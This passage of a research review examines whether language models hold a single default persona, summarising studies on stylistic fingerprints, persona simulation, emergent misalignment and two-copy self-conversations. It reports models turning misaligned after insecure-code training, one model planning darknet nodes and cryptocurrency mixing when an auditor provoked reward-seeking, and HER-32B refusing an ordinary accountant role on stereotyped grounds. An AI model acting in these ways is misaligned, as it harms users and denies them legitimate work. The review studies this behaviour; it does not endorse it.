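Style is another kind of evidence, because the same habits can appear in answers on any topic. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

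They then changed the texts to find out what gave the models away, training a new classifier each time.

| What remained of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Since a paraphrase or translation replaces most of the original wording, the models' responses must also differ in content and organisation. For example, GPT-4o tended to go into detail, while Claude was more direct. These results do not contradict *Artificial Hivemind*, because two models can both compare time to a river but use different words and formatting.

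The differences persist in newer models. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, argue that each model has something like an idiolect, one person's habits of expression. In essays by six current models on the same four topics, the rate of contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. They also describe an earlier comparison of texts about diabetes, in which ChatGPT tended to use the word "glucose" and Gemini "sugar".

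A recognisable style doesn't show that a model has a single persona, because a classifier only needs the models to differ from each other. If one model spoke as eight characters who all overused the word "certainly", the classifier could identify it easily. Sun and colleagues also tested four base models, which have no single default speaker, and their classifier was right 87.3 percent of the time. Computer code can be recognisable too, though it leaves little room for character. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites work by Bisztray and colleagues, who identified with 95.4 percent accuracy which of five models had written a piece of code.

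A style can also pass from one model to another. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. When they fine-tuned copies of one base model on answers from two different models, a classifier told the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. Style depends heavily on a model's training examples, but these tests did not check whether the models also picked up values or claims about the speaker.

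*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that chat models' default personas have their own writing styles, but that the same models can simulate personas that write differently. A classifier trained only on default answers would measure the default style without showing whether the model can write in others.

### Asking about preferences

Questions about preferences are more relevant to persona. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight tries, while most models said cheddar and apple. Such consistent, unusual choices resemble personal tastes, though GPT-5.6 Terra also chose mango every time, and mango made up 77 percent of all answers other than apple. "Name a fruit" is also not quite a question about what the speaker likes.

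A more informative test would ask several such questions in the same conversation and check which answers go together. Suppose a model has two equally likely personas, one who likes gouda and mango and one who likes cheddar and apple. Over many conversations, the effective number of cheeses and of fruits would each be 2. A single persona who chose independently at random from the same cheeses and fruits would produce the same figures. However, the two personas would produce only 2 combinations of cheese and fruit, while the single persona would produce 4. Parikh's data cannot distinguish these cases because every question started a new conversation.

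Answers within one conversation may agree simply because the model can read its earlier answers and keeps later ones consistent with them. The experimenter would need to vary the order of the questions and include some with no obvious connection, such as one about a favourite cheese and one about telling white lies.

Repeated self-descriptions have a different weakness, because a developer may have trained the model to give a standard reply when someone asks who it is. That reply may be the same in a thousand conversations even if the model's tastes and values vary when the subject changes. Self-descriptions are therefore more useful when the experimenter compares them with the model's choices elsewhere. For example, if a model calls itself cautious in every run but recommends a reckless investment in half of them, its character isn't stable even though its self-description is.

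## Can the model still play other people when asked?

Repeated sampling without an assigned role mostly shows a model's default persona. Saying that the model cannot leave this persona when a user asks for someone else is a stronger claim. Hamilton's story experiment was an early test of this, but its prompts described each author by only a few features. Later studies give models much more detailed characters to play, and some compare the models' answers with real people's.

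### A population of 1,144 characters

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, first released in April 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model can play a whole population. They wrote each persona as a list of 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies and personality traits. After removing impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, they had 1,144 personas. Eight models then played every persona while taking a 44-item personality test, responding to 131 moral dilemmas and writing three self-introductions.

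Each item of the personality test is a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", which the persona rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A persona's 44 ratings define a point in a 44-dimensional space, and the population of personas forms a cloud of points. The ratings of 2,058 Americans form a second cloud for comparison. Xiao and colleagues describe the shape of each cloud with three measures.

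Coverage is the share of the human cloud that the simulated one reaches. Around each person, draw a ball just large enough to contain that person's five nearest neighbours. Then

coverage = balls containing at least one simulated persona / all balls

The human sample scores 1.00 against itself, but a model shouldn't be expected to match that, because even 1,144 new people from the same population would leave some balls empty by chance. A ball stays empty when the five nearest neighbours of the person at its centre, out of the 2,057 original people and 1,144 new ones, all belong to the original sample. The expected coverage for the new people is therefore 1 − (2,057/3,201)⁵, or about 0.89.

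Uniformity describes how evenly the points are spread, and the Hopkins statistic measures it. Drop random probe points into the space, and let u be the distance from a probe to the nearest persona. Let w be the distance from a randomly chosen persona to its own nearest neighbour. In its simplest form, the statistic is

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

For randomly scattered points, H is about 0.5. If the personas form tight clumps, w is small and most probes land in the gaps, so H approaches 1. If the personas sit on a regular grid, H falls towards 0.

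Complexity is the number of independent directions in which neighbouring personas differ, which the paper estimates with the local intrinsic dimension (LID). If rᵢ is the distance from a persona to its i-th nearest neighbour, and the estimate uses k neighbours, then

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

The number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r along a line, r² on a plane and rᵈ in d dimensions. The ratio rᵢ/rₖ is therefore roughly (i/k)^(1/d). Its logarithm averages about −1/d when k is large, so the formula returns d.

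The table shows the results for people and five of the models. It also includes two measures of how the models followed their personas, which the next part explains.

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins | Complexity | Fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
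| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-4B's coverage is not far below that of people (0.80 versus 0.89), but its complexity is only half theirs. A ball counts as reached however the personas inside it are arranged, so even a fairly flat cloud of personas can reach most of the balls.

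MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, has the opposite problem. Its complexity is well above the human figure, but its personas reach only 6 percent of the human neighbourhoods. A likely reason is that human answers are correlated. For example, people who call themselves talkative seldom call themselves quiet. Answers without these correlations vary in more directions than human answers and form combinations that few people would give. The model's self-introductions fit this explanation. Three introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas, and only 17 percent of the variation in their language came from the persona.

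Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 personas from each model, and the larger samples did not remove the collapse.

The human comparison has two weaknesses. The reference sample is American, while the personas come from many countries. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because a worldwide sample would be harder to cover. However, a convincing Nigerian persona might fall outside an American neighbourhood simply because the two populations differ. The profiles may also cause some clumping, because they describe personality with coarse labels such as "high neuroticism". If each of the five traits is only high or low, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a model that followed the labels closely would tend to produce 32 clumps.

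### Collapse depends on the task

A model can be narrow on one task and varied on another. On the personality test, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle rating 84 percent of the time, and its effective number of answers per item was 1.36 out of 5. On the moral dilemmas, its effective number was 4.27, the highest of any model. It used the whole scale on the dilemmas, but there is no human reference to show whether it used the scale as people would.

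The persona's politics hardly affected the moral judgements. Political identity explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's ratings, and Qwen3-32B's most liberal and most conservative personas favoured the same rating on one socially sensitive question. The prompt's instruction to judge each dilemma as an impartial outside observer may have contributed to this. Liberals and conservatives might also often agree about the dilemmas, which were personal disputes in which either the narrator or the others were in the wrong.

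On average, the models stated the persona's gender in 89 percent of self-introductions and the country in 86 percent, but the age in only 30 percent and the social class in 23 percent. These figures come from keyword searches, which miss personas who reveal their class by describing their job or neighbourhood. Llama-3.1-8B organised every persona's introduction in the same way, starting with a greeting and personal details and ending with a philosophical reflection and a recap.

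### Why faithful characters become caricatures

Most ways of evaluating role-play ask whether each character matches its description. Xiao and colleagues measured this fidelity with a rank correlation, which is high when personas described as having more of a trait also score higher on it. They measured the gap between the high and low groups with Cohen's d:

d = (mean of the high group − mean of the low group) / standard deviation within the groups

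Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had an average d above 6. Personality research counts a d of 2 as very large, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the personas were described as high or low to begin with. If people's scores on a trait follow a bell curve, comparing the highest fifth with the lowest fifth gives a d of about 6, and comparing the top 2.5 percent with the bottom 2.5 percent gives 13.7, the value for Qwen3-32B.

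Rank correlation encourages this exaggeration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the extraverts average 3.3 and the introverts 2.7, ordinary variation will put some introverts above some extraverts and lower the correlation. Moving the extraverts towards 5 and the introverts towards 1 removes the overlap. The members of each group must also become alike, because the averages of two groups on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, and a d of 13.7 therefore requires a standard deviation below 0.3 points within the groups.

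The faithful models leave their default persona but fail to reproduce the differences among introverts. Lower fidelity does not solve this, since MiniMax-M2-Her had the smallest gap but was also the furthest from the human data.

Some characters are also harder to play than others. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of late 2025 play 800 characters from stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model started each performance at 5 points, deducted points for anything out of character and added a small bonus for longer dialogues. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models often caricatured villains by replacing their manipulation with plain aggression.

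The largest drop came between flawed characters and egoists, so selfishness seems to be enough to make a character harder to play. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Their experiment can't confirm this because they tested no base models, and manipulation may be harder to write than kindness. The judge was also a language model, so its scores could reflect a narrow picture of how a villain behaves.

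### Training a model to play characters

In the two pairs that Xiao and colleagues compared, training a model on many characters narrowed the range of people it portrayed. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on characters from literature to make CoSER-Llama-8B, coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 and the Hopkins statistic rose from 0.69 to 0.91, meaning that the personas were more tightly clumped. The gap between high and low groups shrank, but so did fidelity. The personas had become less exaggerated mainly because they differed less.

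The same kind of fine-tuning turned Qwen3-32B into CoSER-Qwen-32B, and further training with reinforcement learning produced HER-32B.

| Model | Coverage | Complexity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 11.0 |

Reinforcement learning made the answers more complex but moved them further from people's answers. This evidence comes from only two families of models, and training on a broader set of characters might work better. But a model can practise playing characters and still produce a narrower population.

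### How much of this comes from post-training?

All eight models had gone through post-training, so the study can't separate its effects from those of pre-training. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because they can't reliably follow persona instructions. If a base model failed to play an elderly electrician from Lyon, nobody could tell whether it was unable to portray the character or just hadn't followed the instruction.

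*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, released in June 2026, did include base models. For each persona, the researchers asked the model a fixed set of questions about tastes and attitudes, then averaged the activity of its final layer over the answers to get one vector. The average distance between these vectors indicates how differently the model represents the personas.

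The simplest personas had only an age and a gender. The researchers then added education, a decision style and a background, one at a time. The distance between personas shrank in every model, though it should have grown if extra details make people more distinct. The researchers measured collapse as the percentage fall in this distance from the simplest personas to the most detailed.

| Model | Age and gender | Five attributes | Fall |
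|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.1 | 6.0 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | 14.4 | 5.9 | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, base | 8.2 | 5.8 | 29% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, instruction-tuned | 14.2 | 6.4 | 55% |

The paper concludes that alignment training amplifies the collapse. The percentages support this, but the distances suggest a different reading. The instruction-tuned models started with much larger differences between personas and ended up with about the same differences as the base models. With five attributes, LLaMA's personas were even slightly further apart after tuning. What tuning changed most was the response to a bare age and gender, perhaps because the tuned models turned these few details into stronger stereotypes. (The Qwen versions may also differ in more than their post-training, since only the tuned one is labelled as a vision model.)

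Averaging the attributes would also cause some shrinkage. If each attribute contributed equally and independently to the persona's vector, distances would fall in proportion to 1/√n for n attributes. Going from two to five would then reduce them by 37 percent, close to the base Qwen model's 35 percent. Averaging doesn't explain the tuned version, whose distances fell by 47 percent as soon as education was added, rather than the predicted 18 percent. The tuned model's distances stayed about the same when the researchers expanded a description from 15 to 2,050 tokens without adding attributes, so longer prompts are not the cause either.

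A second experiment checked whether groups that disagree in reality also disagree in simulation. For pairs of demographic groups, the researchers correlated the distance between the human answers with the distance between the simulated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.30 for a small base model on political opinions to −0.37 for GPT-4o on the attractiveness of websites. These correlations are probably lower than they would be for all pairs, because the test used only pairs that disagreed strongly, which left less variation to predict. Tuning had an inconsistent effect, lowering the correlation for Qwen-72B on both political opinions and moral choices but hardly changing it for LLaMA.

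Xiao and colleagues' objection applies to all these comparisons. If a persona description has little effect on a base model's output, its simulated men and women will start close together, and the distance between them will have less room to shrink. A smaller percentage fall in that distance could then reflect weaker instruction following as well as a richer set of characters.

### Giving a base model a character without instructions

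Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a base model can also take on a character from a sample of someone's dialogue, and they cite earlier work that used life stories. In their experiment, they gave base models a conversation to continue and told the matching tuned models to simulate the user. They tested seven pairs of models on five collections of conversations, with eight continuations for each context.

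In one conversation about planning a trip, the simulated user had a list of private wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker asked how they were, the real person and the base model both said they were doing well and said thanks. The tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, tuned models were labeled as expressing three to seven times as many wishes per message as people or base models. This resembles the exaggeration in the personality test, because the tuned model displays its assigned attributes at the first opportunity.

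On Reddit conversations, the base model's continuations were more varied than the tuned model's in every pair. On another measure, where 1 means generated and human messages are statistically indistinguishable, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. So base models can produce a wide range of realistic speakers when the prompt looks like ordinary text. The experiment doesn't show that they could keep 1,144 specified people distinct, because a short conversation leaves much of the speaker's identity unspecified. Kang and colleagues also note that base models sometimes go off topic and may lose track of a person's intentions in long conversations. They propose having a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one without changing it.

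Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, separate the benefit of following instructions from the loss of variety. They asked models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 surveys and experiments. The score compares the model's prediction Q with the human distribution P and a uniform guess U:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

Total variation distance (TVD) is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0.

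Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than their base versions. A statistical analysis attributed a gain of 6.46 points to the direct effect of tuning, probably better instruction following, and a loss of 1.74 points to less varied predictions. This supports both sides of the argument about base models, since they understand the task less well, but post-training removes some of the variety that the task needs.

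### Describing a population and playing its members

In *SimBench*, the tuned models stated percentages for a whole group. A model may do this well but play individual members of the group badly. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) compared the two tasks using character profiles based on 2,414 real survey respondents from Turkey. In one condition, a Qwen model estimated how a population would divide among several options. In the other, the same model played 40 characters separately and chose one option as each.

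The most popular option received 36 percent in the direct estimates and 69 percent when the characters chose for themselves, averaged over four scenarios and five repetitions. Entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.77 nats, roughly equivalent to going from 4.3 to 2.2 equally common options. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. The characters agreed most when one option was the sensible choice, but they also converged when the choice was a matter of taste.

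A model playing many people can seem to have a single persona even if it represents every character correctly. Suppose each of 40 people has a 60 percent chance of choosing tea and a 40 percent chance of choosing coffee. In a real group, about 16 people would choose coffee. If the model gives each person's most likely answer, all 40 choose tea, so the variety is lost when the model picks each character's answer.

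The direct estimates are an imperfect standard, because on survey questions the same method produced more variation than the real population had. But for one past election, Özkan could compare the characters' votes with the official result. The largest party had won 42.6 percent of the vote, while the characters gave it 88 percent. Özkan points out that the survey answers lacked much of what determines a vote, including loyalty to a candidate, so supporters of quite different parties could have nearly identical profiles. No model could have told those voters apart using only their profiles, but it could still have split them between the parties.

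A character's traits can also influence its choices without overriding the model's default. When GLM-5.2 played people booking a flight, its characters chose the cheapest option 80 percent of the time. Those with high incomes chose comfort 32 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those with middle incomes.

### Losing hold of a character

These models may all be narrow, but most can stay in the character they produce. In a May 2026 paper, Costa and Vicente propose that losing this ability is one aspect of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

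Their models played 100 characters and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. One character was a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora, and one statement was that all children need to learn respect for authority. Two numbers summarise the answers:

S = the spread between characters' average ratings, averaged over the statements

R = 1 / the average spread of one character's repeated ratings

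If a model had settled firmly on one persona, it would give the same answers every time, whether asked to play the tour guide or anyone else, so S would be close to zero and R would be high. After harmful training, S rose, and R fell so far that the spread of repeated answers roughly quadrupled.

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's highest and lowest ratings for the same character and statement differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations. This happened in only two combinations after training on harmless code and in none before either training. Training on harmless code also made many ratings unstable, but most of those moved by only one point. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o could still answer ordinary questions. It made no mistakes in a simple lookup task with the same response format, and none of the four models had a statistically detectable loss on a general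 knowledge test.

The rise in S may reflect more extreme answers rather than a better ability to differentiate characters. An earlier abstract by Costa and Vicente described S as a measure of that ability, which would make the rise an improvement and seem to contradict the idea that the model confuses its characters. The current version of the paper emphasizes extreme answers more. If two characters who used to answer 2 and 3 now answer 0 and 5, their averages are further apart even though the model has lost the milder positions between them. The share of GPT-4o's ratings that were either 0 or 5 rose from 19 to 73 percent, compared with 48 percent after harmless training.

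More direct evidence of confusion comes from the internal activity of Qwen3-235B while it read 1,000 persona descriptions. Costa and Vicente calculated the effective number of directions in which this activity varied. In the final layer, this number was 10.5 percent lower after harmful training than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that drop were specific to the harmful data. Averaged over all 94 layers, the specific drop was only about half a percentage point. These results come from one model with one training run per condition, so the evidence that the model holds characters less steadily is much stronger than the evidence that it cannot tell them apart.

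Another explanation of emergent misalignment is that training replaces the Assistant with a darker character, which the model could then play fairly consistently. To test this, Costa and Vicente had three of the original models play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. In these roles, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. When the models trained on insecure code answered without a role, they still rated both highly, so their answers did not match any of the villains tested. The training may still have made the Assistant both darker and less stable.

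### What "one persona" can mean for a population

In the personality test, most of the models varied their answers between characters. *chameleon limit*, a blog post about Xiao and colleagues' study, describes the results as a chain of small islands. The persona description determines which island a character lands on, but has little influence on where it lands there.

Information theory can express the difference between this and a single persona. Let X be the profile in the prompt and Z the character that the model actually plays. The amount of information about the profile that survives in the character is

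I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

If a model could play only one character, H(Z) would be zero and its output would carry no information about the profile it was given. If each of 1,144 profiles reliably produced one of eight equally common characters, the output would carry 3 of the 10.2 bits needed to identify a profile. A user who tried two contrasting profiles would probably see two different characters, and might need to try dozens to notice how often the same eight recurred.

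The formula also shows why variety alone doesn't prove that a model can play other people. MiniMax-M2-Her gave many different answers, so H(Z) may be high, but much of that variety did not depend on the profile. Harmful fine-tuning similarly raises H(Z | X), because a model asked to play the same tour guide plays a different person from one answer to the next.

It is less certain that the islands are demographic stereotypes. *Persona Collapse*, a co-author's summary of the April version, reports that the models' answers often follow coarse demographic categories, but politics explained almost none of the variation in moral judgements. There is clearer evidence of stereotypes about personality. HER-32B refused to play one accountant, partly on the grounds that high neuroticism and low agreeableness seemed incompatible with a stable accounting career. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept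 such profiles because some real accountants are neurotic and disagreeable.

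## Where do two copies of a model end up when they talk freely?

When two copies of a model talk freely, they have no assigned task and, unlike in a role-play test, no assigned character, so what they write depends on the model and a line or two of instructions. These conversations are therefore useful for finding a default persona, but the model is also likely to run out of content in them. If many of the conversations end alike, the copies may share a favourite topic, a characteristic manner, or just a tendency to repeat themselves once they have nothing left to say.

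### How a self-conversation works

An experimenter opens two sessions of the same model and gives both a short instruction. Software then passes each copy's reply to the other as a user message, so both copies respond as the assistant. The experimenter usually fixes the number of turns in advance, so the copies have to keep replying after they say goodbye unless the set-up includes a way to stop.

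Two details of this design can influence the results. In the transcripts that Anthropic published, the copies mention from the first turn that they are talking to another AI, which makes the nature of AI an obvious subject. The opening instructions "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want" also mean much the same thing, so a topic that recurs after both might not recur after a question about tax.

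### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known result is still Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Anthropic counted the words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each and found the conversations uniform. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" and "dance" each appeared in at least 99 percent of them.

The conversations moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to cosmic unity. The models drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned a supernatural being. In the last phase, their messages shrank to "Namaste", a folded-hands emoji or a stage direction such as "[Perfect stillness]".

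These phases were not equally common. Anthropic reported that 90 to 100 percent of conversations turned to philosophy early on, but only that "most" had reached cosmic themes by turn 30. Later accounts often merge the two. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the rate of bliss at about 100 percent, and Ko and Geiping apply the figure of over 90 percent to the whole progression.

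The symbols varied more than the words. The most common emoji, a dizzy star, appeared in 65.5 percent of the conversations. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 percent. It averaged 15 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 in total, but roughly nine tenths of those came from one conversation that contained 2,725.

The topic and the warm manner were more consistent than the near-silence at the end. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual phase. The near-silence may therefore be what this contemplative, grateful persona produces when a conversation continues long after the copies would have ended it.

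But the lack of a task can't be the whole cause. Anthropic also ran automated safety tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13 percent of these interactions still reached the same state within 50 turns, a much lower rate than without a task. In one test, an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous reward-seeking. The model began with plans for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing, and ended with lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

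### How a small leaning could grow

In *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview with Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, Jake Eaton described the conversations as "some sort of feedback loop". Ko and Geiping cite a more specific version from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which each copy reflects and slightly intensifies its partner's positive tendencies, and the effect compounds from turn to turn.

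A simple model makes the idea concrete. Let xₜ be how strongly turn t leans in some direction, such as warmth. Each reply adds a small lean b of its own and reflects the lean of the previous message, multiplied by a factor g:

xₜ₊₁ = b + g xₜ

Each reply leans by only b when the messages come from a user with no such lean, but the lean builds up when two copies talk to each other. The table uses b = 0.1 and starts from a neutral opening.

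| Factor g | Lean after 7 turns | Lean after 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 16.4 |

When g is below 1, the lean settles at b / (1 − g). When g is above 1, as "slightly intensified" implies, the lean grows until the messages can't get any warmer. After that, the two copies can do little but repeat their superlatives.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a leaning too small for users to notice could dominate a conversation between copies. They also fit the seven-turn conversations, which ended before the leaning had grown much. On this account, the ending exaggerates a real tendency of the model. The account doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4 leaned towards the spiritual, and it implies that a model with a different leaning should end up somewhere else.

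### Later Claude models

Newer Claude models ended up somewhere else. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Each conversation began with some variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the main results.

| Model | Typical feature | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mostly about consciousness | 72% |
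| Claude Haiku 4.5 | mostly about the conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mostly about the exchange as a performance | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | mostly about uncertainty | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | ended in spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ended in single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ended in single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ended by discussing its inability to end | 55% |

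Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5 percent of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The blissful ending disappeared completely starting with the 4.5 generation, so it is neither a general result of letting two copies of a language model talk for long enough nor a lasting feature of Claude.

With 200 conversations per model, a share near 60 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could be chance. The fall from 72 percent to under 5 percent is too large to be chance. The newer topics were also less dominant. Only half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experiences.

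The models differed most in their use of emoji. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 just 0.2. The choice of emoji varied by generation. Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 favoured stars and infinity signs, while Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 used waving hands, thumbs up and simple smiles. Mythos Preview preferred waves, seedlings and the moon. A set of emoji shared by several models is more likely a habit from similar training than a sign of individual character.

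The endings of Mythos Preview's conversations look least like a breakdown. In one conversation, the copies questioned whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, then wrote a sonnet together. When they tried to finish, each answered the other's handshake emoji with another handshake and a promise that this would be the last word. One of them then sent a turtle, apparently an allusion to an image they had discussed for the sonnet. A reader who saw only the final messages would have taken the turtle for noise, so an ending in single symbols can have meaning that depends on the earlier conversation.

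The copies were also right that they couldn't stop, because the experiment required 30 turns. Two people who had to keep answering each other after saying goodbye would probably talk about that too. Anthropic describes this repetitive ending as circular, but much of the repetition comes from the rule that somebody must always reply. The copies' interest in whether a feeling is real or rehearsed came earlier, usually in the first turn, and is better evidence of a characteristic manner.

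Anthropic was unsure whether the distinct "personalities" it saw in these conversations were more than trained stylistic tendencies. Some copies began by inventing a small task for themselves but abandoned it within a few turns. One might expect a speaker with strong interests of its own to pursue them for longer. However, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had different preoccupations under the same instructions, so the difference between them went beyond surface style.

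Results for newer models are scarce. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, lists a section on self-conversations in its table of contents. Anthropic had reported the Opus 4 conversations under model welfare. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found "few surprises" in the model welfare part of the card after Fable 5.1's (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The percentages from April may not hold for these models.

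### A user who only says "hi"

A second test in the Mythos Preview card replaces the partner with a user who repeatedly sends only "hi". In earlier informal trials, models had reacted quite differently from one another. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became irritated, warned that it would stop responding, and then did. Claude Opus 3 treated the greetings as a meditative ritual, Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. These were one-off trials, so the same model might have reacted differently on another attempt.

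Anthropic first studied the responses at scale with Mythos Preview. The model often wrote epic stories that lasted dozens of turns. One had a shelf of prime numbers called Gerald, Maureen and Doug, and a candle that went out at the hundredth greeting. In another, eleven animals from the land of "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Anthropic describes each conversation as creative and unique.

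Their structure was much more regular. For about seven turns, the model commented on the odd pattern of greetings. It then began some form of entertainment, such as a story, a newsletter or a series of facts, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Finally, the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a plain "hi". Loneliness and the wish to be heard were frequent themes.

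The stories' characters and plots vary a lot across runs, but their themes and order of events recur, as if the same author had written them all. The reverse happens in the OLMo and base-model loops, where the text repeats but could come from any speaker. The final emoji may come from running out of content, since a hundred greetings with no new information could leave even a model that writes varied stories with nothing to add.

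The test also complicates the idea that the copies amplify each other. The stories still escalated when the user said only "hi", which reflects no warmth, drama or mysticism back to the model. The model can evidently build on its own earlier replies, which remain in the conversation, so a partner with the same leanings may speed up the escalation but isn't necessary. Mythos Preview also didn't spend these conversations mainly on its uncertainty, so its main topic depended on whether it was talking to another AI or to an unusually persistent user.

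### GPT-5.2 and Grok

Other companies' models have their own recurring topics. In an informal test in February 2026, an experimenter told two copies of a model that each was a helpful assistant, gave them an open-ended invitation and let them talk for 30 turns. Each model had five conversations, one for each of five invitations.

Copies of GPT-5.2 wrote governance frameworks and checklists, numbered the versions and corrected each other's details until they ran out of turns. In one conversation, they refined a career-planning document called a "Growth Contract" to version 3.1. They hardly discussed philosophy. Copies of Claude Opus 4 given the same kind of invitation ended up talking blissfully about cosmic unity, so freedom alone does not explain that outcome.

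The experimenter then tried to suppress the habit with a new system prompt that forbade frameworks, protocols, version numbers, code, decision trees and several related things, and asked for a natural conversation. The copies began by discussing why busy days can feel empty. But by turn 22, one was asking the other to choose two words from a menu so it could prescribe a ten-minute exercise. The last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph, including a list of forbidden words.

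A third version kept the ban and added a topic, rock climbing. The conversation stayed on climbing but was unusually technical. The copies traced a fall to a chain of causes in which the hips shift, weight comes off the feet, and the grip fails. The conversations were much alike across three runs.

GPT-5.2 treated boredom, climbing and career planning all as systems with parts to adjust. This is a clearer case of a characteristic manner than anything in the Opus 4 conversations, because it stayed the same across subjects. When the experimenter asked for climbing without the ban, the copies also ran out of content. The conversation narrowed to the difficulty grades of different gyms and ended with the copies repeating "Grades are local" to each other word for word. The manner had appeared well before this loop and was almost absent from it.

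Grok 4.1 Fast escalated in its own way, with capital letters and invented cosmic words. When the experimenter told one copy to act as a user, the two began with spreadsheets and moved on to fantasy football, video games and sausage recipes. This everyday material kept the topics varied, but the tone still escalated until nearly every message was in capitals and full of emoji.

These results rest on a handful of transcripts per model, which the experimenter read and summarised. Someone who expects GPT-5.2 to build systems may see a system in any well-organised answer. Still, trying to forbid the behaviour was a useful test of whether it would return after a disturbance. The conversation drifted back to it, as also happened in janus's similar test with the answer about bugs.

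### OLMo's loops and the base-model theory

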